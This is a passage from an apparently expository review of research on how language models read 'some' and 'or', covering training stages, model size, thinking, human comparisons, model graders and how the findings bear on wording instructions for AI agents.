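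Developers can also train a model to reason about what the speaker left unsaid. In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own practice problems about implied meaning and discard the worse half. The model then solved the rest with instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said instead, which is the comparison at the centre of Grice's derivation. The researchers trained the model on the solutions it had judged correct, with the instructions removed, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the model itself judged correct. Its judgments matched people's on 80 of 100 sampled answers.

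Average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning rose by 5.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B. To find out whether the comparison with other things the speaker could have said mattered, the researchers repeated the procedure with a general instruction to reason about meaning in context. Qwen3-14B then gained 3.0 points, so the comparison accounts for slightly less than half of its improvement. On one of the tests, errors that an automatic rater classed as too literal fell from 30 to 15, but errors from inferences that the context didn't support did not decrease.

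None of those tests focuses on "some" or "or", but Kou and colleagues ran the trained 8B model on their own items. With full thinking, it gave the strengthened reading for 19.2 percent of the "some" items and 21.2 percent of the "or" items, compared with 0.0 and 1.0 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. These increases were larger than those from adding the sentence about intent in the same model. Accuracy on indirect answers was nearly unchanged at 82.1 percent. However, the ordinary model strengthened both words more often with no thinking, in 29.5 percent of its answers for "some" and 37.4 percent for "or".

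## What model size and post-training do

Unlike changes to reasoning length, building a larger model or training an existing one further changes the weights, and either could alter how the model interprets "some". The first broad comparison of models by size and post-training tested indirect answers rather than "some", and its results are a poor guide to scalar implicatures.

### Indirect answers in four kinds of model

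Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, turned 600 exchanges from an existing dataset into LUDWIG, the test that Kim's and Kou's teams later used. The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, ending once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes". When Juan answers a party invitation with "I have to work", a model passes the item if

*P*(text ending in "no") > *P*(text ending in "yes").

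The two texts differ only in the last word, so their probabilities can be compared. Probabilities were not available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers used the answers these models generated. They tried six wordings of the prompt and averaged the results.

Twenty people judged 150 exchanges each and agreed with the dataset's label 86.2 percent of the time on average. Part of the disagreement comes from wrong labels. In 30 exchanges, at most one of the five raters agreed with the label, and Ruis and colleagues judged 18 of those labels to be wrong. One of the 18 treats the answer "I'm drowning in work" as meaning that the person is not busy.

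The researchers sorted the models into four groups by the training they received after learning to predict text. The table gives the percent accuracy for some of them, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt.

| Further training | Model | 0 examples | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | GPT-3 175B | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| None (base models) | Cohere 52B | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
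| Conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| A separate instruction for each example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| A separate instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Only the last group and base models given several examples did much better. Cohere-command gained almost 13 points from a single example, which seems too little to teach a model about implied meaning. Its accuracy did not fall when the researchers gave the examples random labels, so the examples probably just showed it what kind of answer to give.

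Ruis and colleagues concluded that pragmatic understanding comes from training on a different instruction for each example. Their best evidence is the two Cohere models, because Cohere made Cohere-command by giving the 52-billion-parameter base model this kind of training. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* that OpenAI has not published how it trained them, so nobody outside the company can tell which step made the difference.

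Larger models did better within some families. In a series of four OpenAI models of increasing but undisclosed size, accuracy without examples rose from 56.5 to 64.5, 69.0 and 72.3 percent. With five examples, GPT-3 gained about 0.04 points for each additional billion parameters, and Cohere-command gained 0.15. The researchers extrapolated that GPT-3 would match the average person at 642 billion parameters and Cohere-command at 125 billion. These estimates are rough because each slope came from only two model sizes.

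Later base models scored higher without being larger. Yu and colleagues repeated the test without examples on the Allen Institute's OLMo-2 models. The base models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters scored 71.7, 70.5 and 75.5 percent. GPT-3, which is 25 times as large as the smallest of these, scored 57.7 percent. Yu's team attribute the improvement to larger and better training data. The items had also been public for years by then, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

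GPT-4 reached the human average, 86.5 percent, when the five examples included written reasoning. The same change raised text-davinci-003 from 79.7 to 83.6 percent but lowered the older text-davinci-001 from 74.5 to 67.3 percent. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station, and the reply is "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings with ordinary examples, perhaps because the reply sounds negative, but got it right under five when the examples included reasoning. Those examples also stated that the speaker is cooperative and must be saying something relevant, so some of the gain may come from this guidance, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

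### Why these scores don't predict the reading of "some"

LUDWIG includes scalar implicatures, such as an exchange in which one person asks "You know all these people?" and the other answers "Some." Ruis and colleagues classified 47 of the 600 items as generalized implicatures like this one and 94 as particularized. People found the generalized items easier. All five raters agreed with the label on 39 of the 47, compared with 58 of the 94 particularized items. Most models also did better on the generalized items, and GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mainly from them.

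The test can't establish that GPT-4 reads "some" as "not all". The model has to answer "yes" or "no", but on the literal reading, "Some" leaves open whether the speaker knows everyone, and the test has no option for that. A model could treat both answers as possible and still pick "no" because it is slightly more likely. The question also contains the word "all", which makes the contrast obvious, whereas an IMPPRES item gives the sentence with "some" on its own. And because generalized items make up less than 8 percent of the test, a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 92 percent.

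A model can be worse than another at interpreting indirect answers but better at matching people's scalar inferences. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 61 percent on indirect answers when given no examples, 21 points below GPT-4. Lin and colleagues found that the same model matched people's inferences from scalar adjectives better than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 may have taken their question to be about logic.

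### "Some" and "or" at each stage of training

The Allen Institute publishes its models at several points in their training, which let Kou and colleagues look for the stage at which the reading of "some" changes. The stages are:

- **Pre-training:** the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. For OLMo-3-Think, these answers include reasoning traces.
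- **Preference tuning:** the model sees two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. The models here use a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).
- **Reinforcement learning (RL):** the model writes its own answers, and training rewards the good ones, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program has checked.

Distillation is a form of SFT in which a stronger model has written the answers.

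Each prompt contained the same four solved examples, and the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. The table shows the percentage of strengthened readings, with accuracy on LUDWIG in the last column.

| Model and stage | "Some" | "Or" | Scales like good/excellent | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 75.6 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
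| → SFT on reasoning traces | 39.7 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 76.8 |
| → preference tuning | 53.8 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 75.1 |
| → RL | 32.1 | 42.4 | 4.4 | 74.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base → RL on mathematics | 78.2 | 77.8 | 38.9 | 67.7 |
| base → RL on following instructions | 89.7 | 83.8 | 35.3 | 70.5 |
| base → RL on general tasks | 78.2 | 73.7 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
| base → RL on a mixture | 94.9 | 82.8 | 51.4 | 68.8 |
| Tülu-3 8B, SFT | 46.2 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 76.5 |
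| → preference tuning | 14.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 73.7 |
| → RL | 14.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 75.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 43.6 | 31.3 | 19.6 | 69.8 |
| → SFT | 42.3 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 73.3 |
| → preference tuning | 37.2 | 19.2 | 32.9 | 70.5 |
| → RL | 24.4 | 16.2 | 34.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 41.0 | 7.1 | 32.9 | 66.7 |
| → distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9 | 65.7 | 46.8 | 73.7 |

In the three model families with the usual sequence of training stages, the finished model reads "some" more literally than the earliest version tested, but strengthened readings drop most at a different stage in each. That stage is SFT on reasoning traces in OLMo-3 and preference tuning in Tülu-3, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. In OLMo-2, strengthened readings of "some" drop most during RL, and those of "or" during preference tuning.

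Kou and colleagues predicted before their main runs that RL with checkable rewards would cause the shift, because it rewards a habit of checking what is strictly true. They call the results mixed. In OLMo-3, RL that followed the other stages lowered the rate for "some" from 53.8 to 32.1 percent. RL applied directly to the base model left the rate about the same or raised it, to 94.9 percent in one case. Two other projects applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 7B, and the rates for "some" and "or" hardly changed. RL alone doesn't seem to make models read these words literally, though it may do so in a model that has already learned to reason in a certain style.

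Training on reasoning traces doesn't always have this effect either. The distilled Qwen model was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its rate for "some" was more than twice that of the base model. This applies only to its answers without thinking.

A model's accuracy on the indirect answers in LUDWIG is almost no help in predicting how it reads "some". Across all these versions, that accuracy stays between 66 and 77 percent, while the rate of strengthening "some" ranges from 14 to 95 percent. Tülu-3 after RL is one of the best at indirect answers but strengthens "some" least often.

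Training also changed the effect of thinking. In OLMo-3-Think, thinking lowered the rate of strengthening "some" by 32.1 points after preference tuning but by only 2.6 after the last step of RL. Kou and colleagues suggest that thinking has less strengthening to remove once the model already answers literally without it. But the final model still strengthened about a third of the items without thinking, so thinking could have lowered the rate by more.

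### Literal readings or fewer "yes" answers?

With 26 items for "some" and 33 for "or", each item accounts for three or four points. The drops of 36 points in OLMo-3 and 32 in Tülu-3 are too large to come from a few odd items, but small changes, such as the drop from 43.6 to 42.3 percent in OLMo-2, are not meaningful.

A tendency to answer "yes" is harder to rule out, because "yes" is always the strengthened answer to Kou's main question, even for the two pairings where a sensible person would say "no". If the six pairings are equally common, a person who drew every reasonable inference and no others would score 67 percent. On the same assumption, the OLMo-3 model that scored 94.9 percent must have accepted about 85 percent of the unreasonable inferences, so it seems to agree with nearly everything rather than pick out the reasonable inferences. The distilled Qwen model, which scored 85.9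 percent, must have accepted more than half of the unreasonable ones.

The same doubt applies to the fall during SFT in OLMo-3. The base model was already above 67 percent, and the rate fell for "some", "or" and scales like good/excellent together, as it would if the model had become less likely to say "yes". That could also explain why its accuracy on indirect answers rose by almost 10 points at the same time, since many of those answers are "no". Kou and colleagues checked several finished models for this bias by reversing the question, but they don't report the check for these intermediate versions.

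OLMo-2 provides cleaner evidence. From the base model to the end of RL, the rate fell by 19 points for "some" and 15 for "or", but rose by 15 points for scales like good/excellent. A growing preference for "no" would have lowered all three, so the model's treatment of the two logical words seems to have changed, although the shift is smaller than in the other families.

Even there, the comparison doesn't show the cause, and Kou and colleagues call their training results correlational. The training data, the style of the expected answers and the total amount of training all change from one version to the next, and each recipe has only one published run. To show that reasoning traces made OLMo-3 more literal, researchers would need to train the same base model twice, once on the full answers and once on the same answers without the traces.

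The four RL runs on the OLMo-3 base come closest to such an experiment because they start from the same weights and differ in what the training rewarded. The gap between 78.2 percent with mathematics and 94.9 percent with the mixture suggests that the type of reward affects at least how often the model answers "yes".

According to Yu and colleagues, the Allen Institute used the same instruction and preference data for Tülu-3 and OLMo-2. But preference tuning lowered the rate for "some" by 32 points in Tülu-3 and by 5 in OLMo-2. The effect of a training stage therefore depends on the model it starts from, or on details of the training other than the data.

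### Better explanations from the same models

Yu and colleagues also tracked pragmatic ability through training and found that it improved steadily. Their test, ALTPRAG, uses short conversations with two possible replies. In one conversation, a colleague asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is a plain yes with a remark about having been lazy lately. The other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain what the speaker intends with one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other.

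GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved. Asking about each reply separately gave 1,300 questions. The researchers then tested 22 models from the OLMo-2, OLMoE, Tülu-3 and Qwen3 families. GPT-4.1 graded each model's explanations from 1 to 10 against the references and compared explanations from different training stages of the same model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the later stage's explanation.

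| Model | SFT against base | Preference tuning against SFT | Preference tuning against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Tülu-3 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. Yu and colleagues conclude that pragmatic competence begins in pre-training and grows with each later stage. Ruis and colleagues had earlier found that base models performed close to chance. The findings differ partly because base models improved between the two studies.

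Kou's team also tested two of the models in this table, OLMo-2 7B and Tülu-3 8B. Preference tuning made both better at explaining why a speaker chose certain words, as judged by GPT-4.1, and made them strengthen "some" less often. Tülu-3's explanations improved in about two thirds of the comparisons, while its rate of strengthening "some" fell from 46.2 to 14.1 percent.

These findings are compatible. In ALTPRAG, the task is to state the speaker's intention, and the prompt supplies the alternative reply, so the model doesn't have to generate it. An IMPPRES item doesn't mention "all" until the second sentence, and the model has to infer whether the speaker's choice of "some" matters. A model might be able to explain the implicature of "some" correctly and still answer a yes-or-no question based on the word's literal meaning.

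Some of the improvement on ALTPRAG may also come from better writing rather than better understanding. Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that readers like, and a grader may reward a clear, well-organized explanation even if it shows no more insight. To make the comparison fairer, Yu's team gave all the models a prompt designed to get coherent answers from base models. GPT-4.1's scores correlated with those of two trained annotators at 0.65 to 0.85. This supports the grades, but the annotators may have favored good prose too. ALTPRAG doesn't separate types of implied meaning, so it provides no score for scalar implicature to compare with Kou's figures.

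### Does a larger model strengthen more often?

Larger models wrote better explanations in Yu's test. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 beat the 8-billion-parameter one in 66 percent of comparisons, though both were pre-trained on the same data. Cho found no consistent effect of size on scalar implicatures in Flan-T5 and Qwen2, and Kou's results for Qwen3 are just as uneven. The next table gives the percentage of strengthened readings for all IMPPRES implicature items combined, including those with modals and adjectives, and for a separate set of scales like good/excellent.

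| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPPRES, without thinking | 49.7 | 22.6 | 14.5 |
| IMPPRES, with thinking | 23.2 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Good/excellent scales, without thinking | 16.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Good/excellent scales, with thinking | 8.8 | 10.4 | 8.8 |

Without thinking, the larger models in the table are more literal, except for Qwen3-32B, which strengthened "some" more than twice as often as Qwen3-8B and "or" about one and a half times as often.

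The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted between 86 and 100 percent of the inferences with thinking turned off. Kou and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards "yes" and left the model out of part of their analysis. In the ImplicatureX test, the same model preferred "False" for every "some" item. Its answers probably reflect little understanding in either study, though they would seem extremely pragmatic in Kou and colleagues' study and extremely literal in ImplicatureX.

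The Qwen3 models also differ in more than size. Alibaba distilled the models of up to 14 billion parameters from larger ones, but trained the 32-billion model through a full sequence of stages that included RL. The jump between the 14- and 32-billion models coincides with this change in training, so it can't be credited to size.

To separate the effects of size and post-training, Kou and colleagues compared pairs of models that a developer had trained in the same way. These results show how much thinking changed each model's rate of strengthening, not how high that rate was to begin with. In OLMo-3-Think, thinking affected the larger model more. It lowered the rate for "some" by 11.5 points at 32 billion parameters and left "or" about the same, but made no significant difference to either word at 7 billion. In gpt-oss, the smaller model changed more. High reasoning effort lowered the rate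 for "some" by 30.8 points in the 20-billion version and by 6.4 points, which was not significant, in the 120-billion version.

Adults reject "Some giraffes have long necks" more often than children do, which suggests that strengthening grows with ability. The researchers had predicted that models would develop similarly, with thinking making small models more literal and large ones more pragmatic. For the prediction to hold, this change of direction had to appear in at least two families, with the pragmatic shift at 32 billion parameters or more, and in a pair of models with the same recipe. No family fit the prediction. Thinking made Qwen3-32B much more literal about both "some" and "or", when it should have made the model more pragmatic.

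Scales like good/excellent did show a reversal, though a much smaller one. Thinking lowered the inference rate in Qwen3-4B and raised it in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The direction differed because the larger models started lower; with thinking, all three models had rates between 8.8 and 10.4 percent.

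## What the results predict for reading instructions

The language model experiments described so far asked models to judge statements, for example by saying whether one sentence follows from another or what a speaker believes. None of them gave a model an instruction containing "some" or "or", such as "Delete some of the ten log files", and recorded the action it took. Any prediction about instructions is therefore an inference from other evidence.

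### From judging to acting

Grice's derivation needs a small change before it applies to instructions, because a statement with "some" expresses what the speaker believes, while an instruction expresses what the user wants. A user who says "Delete some of the ten log files" requires the agent to delete at least one. The user could have made the stronger request "Delete all ten" but didn't, so the agent can conclude that the user does not require it to delete all ten. Under the strengthened reading, the user requires at least one file to survive. To reach this reading, the agent must also assume that the user cares whether any file survives.

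When hearers take "some" in a statement to mean "not all", they assume that the speaker knows the facts. Users giving instructions generally know what they want, but they may be indifferent between some and all. Someone who says "Bring in some of the chairs" may be happy for all of them to be brought in.

Predicting a model's actions from its answers takes four further assumptions:

1. The model interprets "some" and "or" in an instruction as it does in a statement.
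2. The interpretation it gives when asked is the one it acts on. Cho's comparison of probabilities and answers is a warning here, since the two correlated only weakly.
3. The test resembles ordinary use. Most test items were a sentence or two long, whereas an agent may also have pages of instructions and the output of several programs in front of it.
4. Nothing else decides the action. An agent may look at the files, run the tests itself, or refuse to delete anything without confirmation.

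Actions are also less informative than answers, because many of them fit both readings. A model that deletes three of the ten log files has complied with the instruction on either reading. Only deleting all ten would show that it had not read "some" as "some but not all".

### Four instructions

Three imaginary readers would treat "some" and "or" differently. A habitual strengthener always takes "some" to exclude "all" and "or" to exclude "both", a literal reader never does, and a context-sensitive reader does so only when the grammar and the user's situation support it. Models have come close to each in at least one test. GPT-3 looked like a habitual strengthener in the story about Laura's letters, Qwen3-8B is nearly a literal reader after full thinking, and gpt-oss-120b at low effort took the speaker's knowledge into account.

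The last column of the table gives a plausible human expectation, not a measured one.

| Instruction | Literal reading | Strengthened reading | Likely expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete some of the ten log files. | Delete one to ten. | Delete one to nine. | Several go and at least one stays. |
| Answer in French or German. | French, German or both | French or German, but not both | One language, and either will do. |
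| Some of the tests failed. Fix the problem. | One or more failed, possibly all. | One or more failed and one or more passed. | Some passed, if the user has seen all the results. |
| If some tests fail, stop. | Stop after any failure. | Stop if some fail and others pass. | Stop after any failure, above all if every test fails. |

**The log files.** A literal reader may delete all ten files. The shortest command may be the one that deletes every log file, and if the user had complained about a full disk, that command would also free the most space. A random choice would almost never have this result, since it is only one of the 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to choose at least one file, but agents don't choose at random. Strengthening rules out only that one choice, so a habitual strengthener would keep at least one file but might delete the other nine, which is unlikely to be what the user wanted.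 Neither reading determines which files to delete, so a context-sensitive reader would probably keep the recent logs or ask. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, that model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Asking seems worth the interruption when a deletion can't be undone.

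**French or German.** "Or" in this instruction offers a free choice, and one language is enough whether or not "or" rules out using both, so all three readers would normally give the same kind of answer. The literal reader might occasionally answer twice, wasting some of the user's time. A habitual strengthener does worse with "Include a photo or a diagram", because it would leave out a useful diagram after finding a photo. A context-sensitive reader could also reply in German to a question asked in German, but all of these differences are minor.

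In the failed-tests example, "some" is part of a report that guides the action. Kou and colleagues use the same remark to explain why their results matter. After thinking, an assistant is more likely to leave open that every test failed, which can affect where it looks for the fault. If every test failed, the most likely cause is a broken setup, such as a missing library. If only a few failed, the cause is probably a bug in the code that those tests check.

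Suppose that before hearing the remark, a model gives a broken setup a probability of 0.3 and an ordinary bug 0.7. For a literal reader the remark fits both causes equally well, so the probability of a broken setup stays at 0.3. A habitual strengthener lowers it to 0. A context-sensitive reader considers what the user has seen. If users who have read the full results say "some" only 5 percent of the time when everything failed, the probability becomes

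(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 0.02.

If the user saw only the first few failures before writing, it stays near 0.3. An agent that can run the tests will soon discover a wrong guess, so the guess does little harm. In a chat with only the user's remark to go on, a model that habitually reads "some" as "some but not all" could spend the whole conversation looking for a bug in code that works.

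**Stopping.** "Some" is inside an if-clause here, where people usually don't strengthen it. With 20 tests, the literal condition holds for 1 to 20 failures, and the strengthened condition for only 1 to 19. If all 20 fail, a habitual strengthener sees no reason to stop and goes on to the next step, which might be releasing the software. The literal and context-sensitive readers both stop. "Or" can cause the same error. Given "If the message contains a name or a phone number, delete it", a habitual strengthener would keep messages that contain both.

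Of these errors, carrying on after every test fails matters most. Deleting all ten log files could do as much harm, but a model that reads "some" literally has 1,022 other ways to comply. A model that habitually reads "some" as "some but not all" makes its mistake every time all the tests fail, and a single missing library can cause that.

Real models may still seldom make this mistake, because a model that knows what tests are for knows that 20 failures are worse than one, and it may stop however it interprets "some". A fair experiment would use a condition where general knowledge doesn't help, such as "If some of the flags are set, skip the file", and set every flag. The rates Kou's team measured can't replace this experiment, because the "some" and "or" items they took from IMPPRES are plain statements without if-clauses.

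Neither fixed reading is safe for all four instructions. A literal reading is safe for "If some tests fail, stop" but risky for "Delete some of the ten log files", because it allows the model to delete all ten. Always reading "some" as "some but not all" reverses the risk, because the model might not stop if every test fails. Thinking made most of the open models that Kou's team tested more literal. If the same holds for instructions, turning thinking on should make the test request safer and the deletion request riskier.

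### What people do when asked for "some"

Psychologists have studied requests with "some", mainly in children. In 2007 Nausicaa Pouscoulous and colleagues compared a judgment task with an action task; Katsos (2017) summarizes the results in *Methods in the acquisition of implicature*. In the judgment task, 91 percent of the children accepted "Some turtles are in the boxes" when all the turtles were in the boxes. In the action task, 147 children aged four to eight and 21 adults heard requests such as "I would like some of the boxes to have a token." If every box already held a token, participants who read "some" literally could leave the boxes alone, but those who strengthened it had to take a token out. Among the four-year-olds, 25 of 34 gave the strengthened response, and the rate rose with age.

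Acting seemed to bring out the strengthened reading, but the two tasks also differed in difficulty. The judgment task required keeping track of three kinds of animal, while the action task used only boxes and tokens. In *‘Some’ Effects of Age, Task, Task Content and Working Memory*, Janssens, Fabry and Schaeken (2014) removed this difference by giving Dutch-speaking children in Belgium five boxes and five marbles in both tasks. The table shows how often the children gave the strengthened response when every box was full.

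| | Request: "I would like some boxes to contain a marble" | Statement: "Some marbles are in the boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 47.1% | 20.0% |
| Five-year-olds | 78.3% | 78.3% |

With matched materials, the five-year-olds strengthened "some" equally often in both tasks. Across both age groups, and including similar items with "some ... not", the rates were 67.1 percent for requests and 61.5 percent for statements, not a significant difference. This somewhat supports the assumption that people interpret "some" the same way in requests and statements.

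The children may have taken marbles out merely because someone had asked them for something, since it is odd to request what is already the case. But one of the three practice requests needed no change, and the experimenter corrected those who got it wrong, so the children had reason to think that doing nothing was allowed.

The closest match to the log files is another request from the same experiment. With all five boxes full, a puppet asked for "some boxes not to contain a marble". A child could satisfy the literal reading by emptying every box. Janssens and colleagues combine the results for this request with those for three others that also allowed either a "some but not all" or an "all" result. The five-year-olds produced a "some but not all" result 90.2 percent of the time and an "all" result 7.6 percent. They could comply with two of the four requests by changing nothing, so the "all"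 results may have come mostly from the other two, where the rate could have been as high as 15 percent. Even five-year-olds, then, seldom do something to all of a set when asked to do it to some, which is more useful to someone about to hand over ten log files than knowing how the children understood the word. The figures can't settle how they understood it, because emptying only two boxes satisfies the literal reading too.

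People who accept a statement with "some" may still notice that it says too little. Katsos describes an experiment in which adults judged "Some of the cards have a star" when either three or all five cards had one. When all five did, they answered "true" 68 percent of the time. They also took longer to answer than when three did, including 14 of the 16 people who accepted the sentence almost every time. In an earlier study by Katsos and Dorothy Bishop, children of five and six chose the expected picture for "The mouse picked up some of the carrots" 87 percent of the time. Katsos argues that children, and to some extent adults, notice when a statement is uninformative but tolerate it.

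If models show the same tolerance, a model that answers a question literally might still act on the strengthened reading, and the low rates that Kou's team found after the models had thought would underestimate how often models act on it. In people, the task can make a large difference to the results. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* reports that researchers have placed the age at which children interpret "some" like adults anywhere from five to preadolescence, depending on the task and how much the context helped.

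### Reasoning and following instructions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that reasoning mostly made models worse at following exact requirements, though it might be expected to help if it makes them more literal. They tested models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions that combine several requirements. The table shows the percentage of requirements that some of the models met, without reasoning and then with it.

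| Model | Source of the reasoning | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt | 75.2 → 59.0 | 55.8 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | 85.6 → 77.3 | 66.8 → 60.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Prompt | 53.0 → 56.4 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompt | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 67.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in thinking | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Separate reasoning model | 85.2 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |

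Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the IFEval score in 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench score in all 14. Built-in thinking and the separate reasoning model, which are closer to how people use reasoning models now, lowered scores by at most two points.

The researchers read all the IFEval samples and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped models produce valid formats and meet precise wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation or translation that broke a rule. While answering, models that had reasoned also paid less attention to the parts of the prompt that stated the requirements, which might explain some of the losses.

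The study by Li and colleagues is relevant because it shows that a model can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. None of the patterns it describes is a misreading of "some" or "or", and a phrase like "at least 400 words" can't be misread that way. Even a perfect measurement of how a model reads "some" would therefore only partly predict its actions. The study also suggests that "more literal" is too broad a description of what thinking does, because the same setting that makes a model use the logical meaning of "some" can make it overlook a plain word limit.

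Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied what users think of a model's replies when they only hint at what they want, as when "I don't know how to start this assignment" works as a request for guidance. They compared ordinary replies with replies to prompts that made the implied intent explicit. Participants rated the second kind as more relevant and of higher quality, and new participants who compared selected pairs directly preferred it more often. The explicit prompts included extra guidance for the model, so the improvement doesn't measure how well models detect hints by themselves, as Hota and Jokinen acknowledge. The hints in the study also add a request that the words don't contain, whereas strengthening "some" removes an option that the words allow. The experiments show that users value replies to what they meant, but they don't show whether a model would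 leave one of the log files alone.

### What developers mean by "literal"

AI companies have described several recent models as literal. OpenAI's developer guide says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* says that model is likely to take instructions "more literally". Anthropic's documentation lists "literal instruction following" as a topic in its guide to Claude Opus 4.8. An older Anthropic guide, for models from 2025, says the company trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations did. Customers who liked it when a model went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for that.

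These descriptions seem to use "literal" to describe scope, meaning that the model does what the user asked and adds little of its own. Linguists use "literal" for the logical meaning of a word, and the two senses can favor opposite actions. Asked to delete some of the ten log files, a model that avoids doing more than necessary might delete two, while the logical meaning of "some" permits it to delete all ten. The companies give no measurements for these descriptions. On the questions that Kou's team asked about speakers' beliefs, thinking moved Claude Opus 4.8 slightly towards the strengthened reading, although its maker lists literal instruction following as one of its traits. The guides are good evidence that users should spell out what they want, but they are weak evidence of how models read "some" and "or".

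### Model graders and rubrics

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader also works from written instructions. Kou and colleagues let models answer in their own words, then had two model raters, a Claude model from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, sort 294 of the answers into pragmatic, literal and hedged. Agreement between the raters was low, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

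A panel of trained annotators also discussed 50 of the answers and agreed on a label for each. The Claude rater matched the panel's labels 77.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, which implies that about 47 percent would have matched by chance. If chance agreement between the two model raters was similar, their kappa of 0.18 means they agreed on only about 57 percent of the answers.

| Rater | Kappa with the panel | 95% interval |
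|---|---|---|
| Claude-family model | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.31 |

The researchers had planned to use gpt-oss-20b as the grader if its kappa reached 0.70. Its kappa was far lower, so they based their main results on fixed answer options. Much of the disagreement between the two raters seems to come from Qwen3-32B. On a separate set of 40 answers, GPT-6 agreed with the Claude rater at 0.58 and with Qwen3-32B at only 0.10. Stronger graders may therefore do better, although GPT-6 and the Claude rater still disagreed on many answers. The panel's labels are also open to question, because its members agreed on them through discussion and the study has no independent judgments to compare them with.

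Recognizing which reading an answer takes is a different job from applying a rubric, so the low kappas don't measure how graders would interpret "some" in their own instructions. They do suggest that developers shouldn't count on a grader to notice the ambiguity. Suppose a rubric says "The answer mentions some of the three causes", and that out of 100 answers, 20 mention no cause, 50 mention one or two, and 30 mention all three. A literal grader passes 80 answers and a habitual strengthener passes 50. They agree on 70 percent, and chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is

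(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The graders agree completely about what every answer contains, but they read one word in the rubric differently, which lowers their kappa to 0.40. The 30 answers that the strengthener fails are the most complete ones. If thinking makes graders more literal, as it did many of the models on Kou's questions, a single grader could mark those answers differently with thinking on than with it off.

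Experiments on actions could avoid this problem. A program can count how many log files are left, and nobody has to interpret an explanation.

### Wording an instruction

A writer can avoid most of these ambiguities by stating the limit that "some" or "or" leaves the reader to infer. The suggestions below are based on what the phrases mean. None of the studies above compared how models responded to the same instruction with and without that limit stated.

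| Original | If the writer means | Explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Delete some of the ten log files. | The old ones can go. | Delete the five oldest of the ten log files. |
| Answer in French or German. | One language is enough. | Answer in exactly one language, French or German. |
| Include a photo or a diagram. | Both are welcome. | Include a photo, a diagram or both. |
| Some of the tests failed. | There may be more failures. | At least three tests failed, and I haven't seen the other results. |
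| If some tests fail, stop. | Any failure counts. | If at least one test fails, stop. |
| The answer mentions some of the three causes. | All three are fine too. | The answer mentions at least one of the three causes. |

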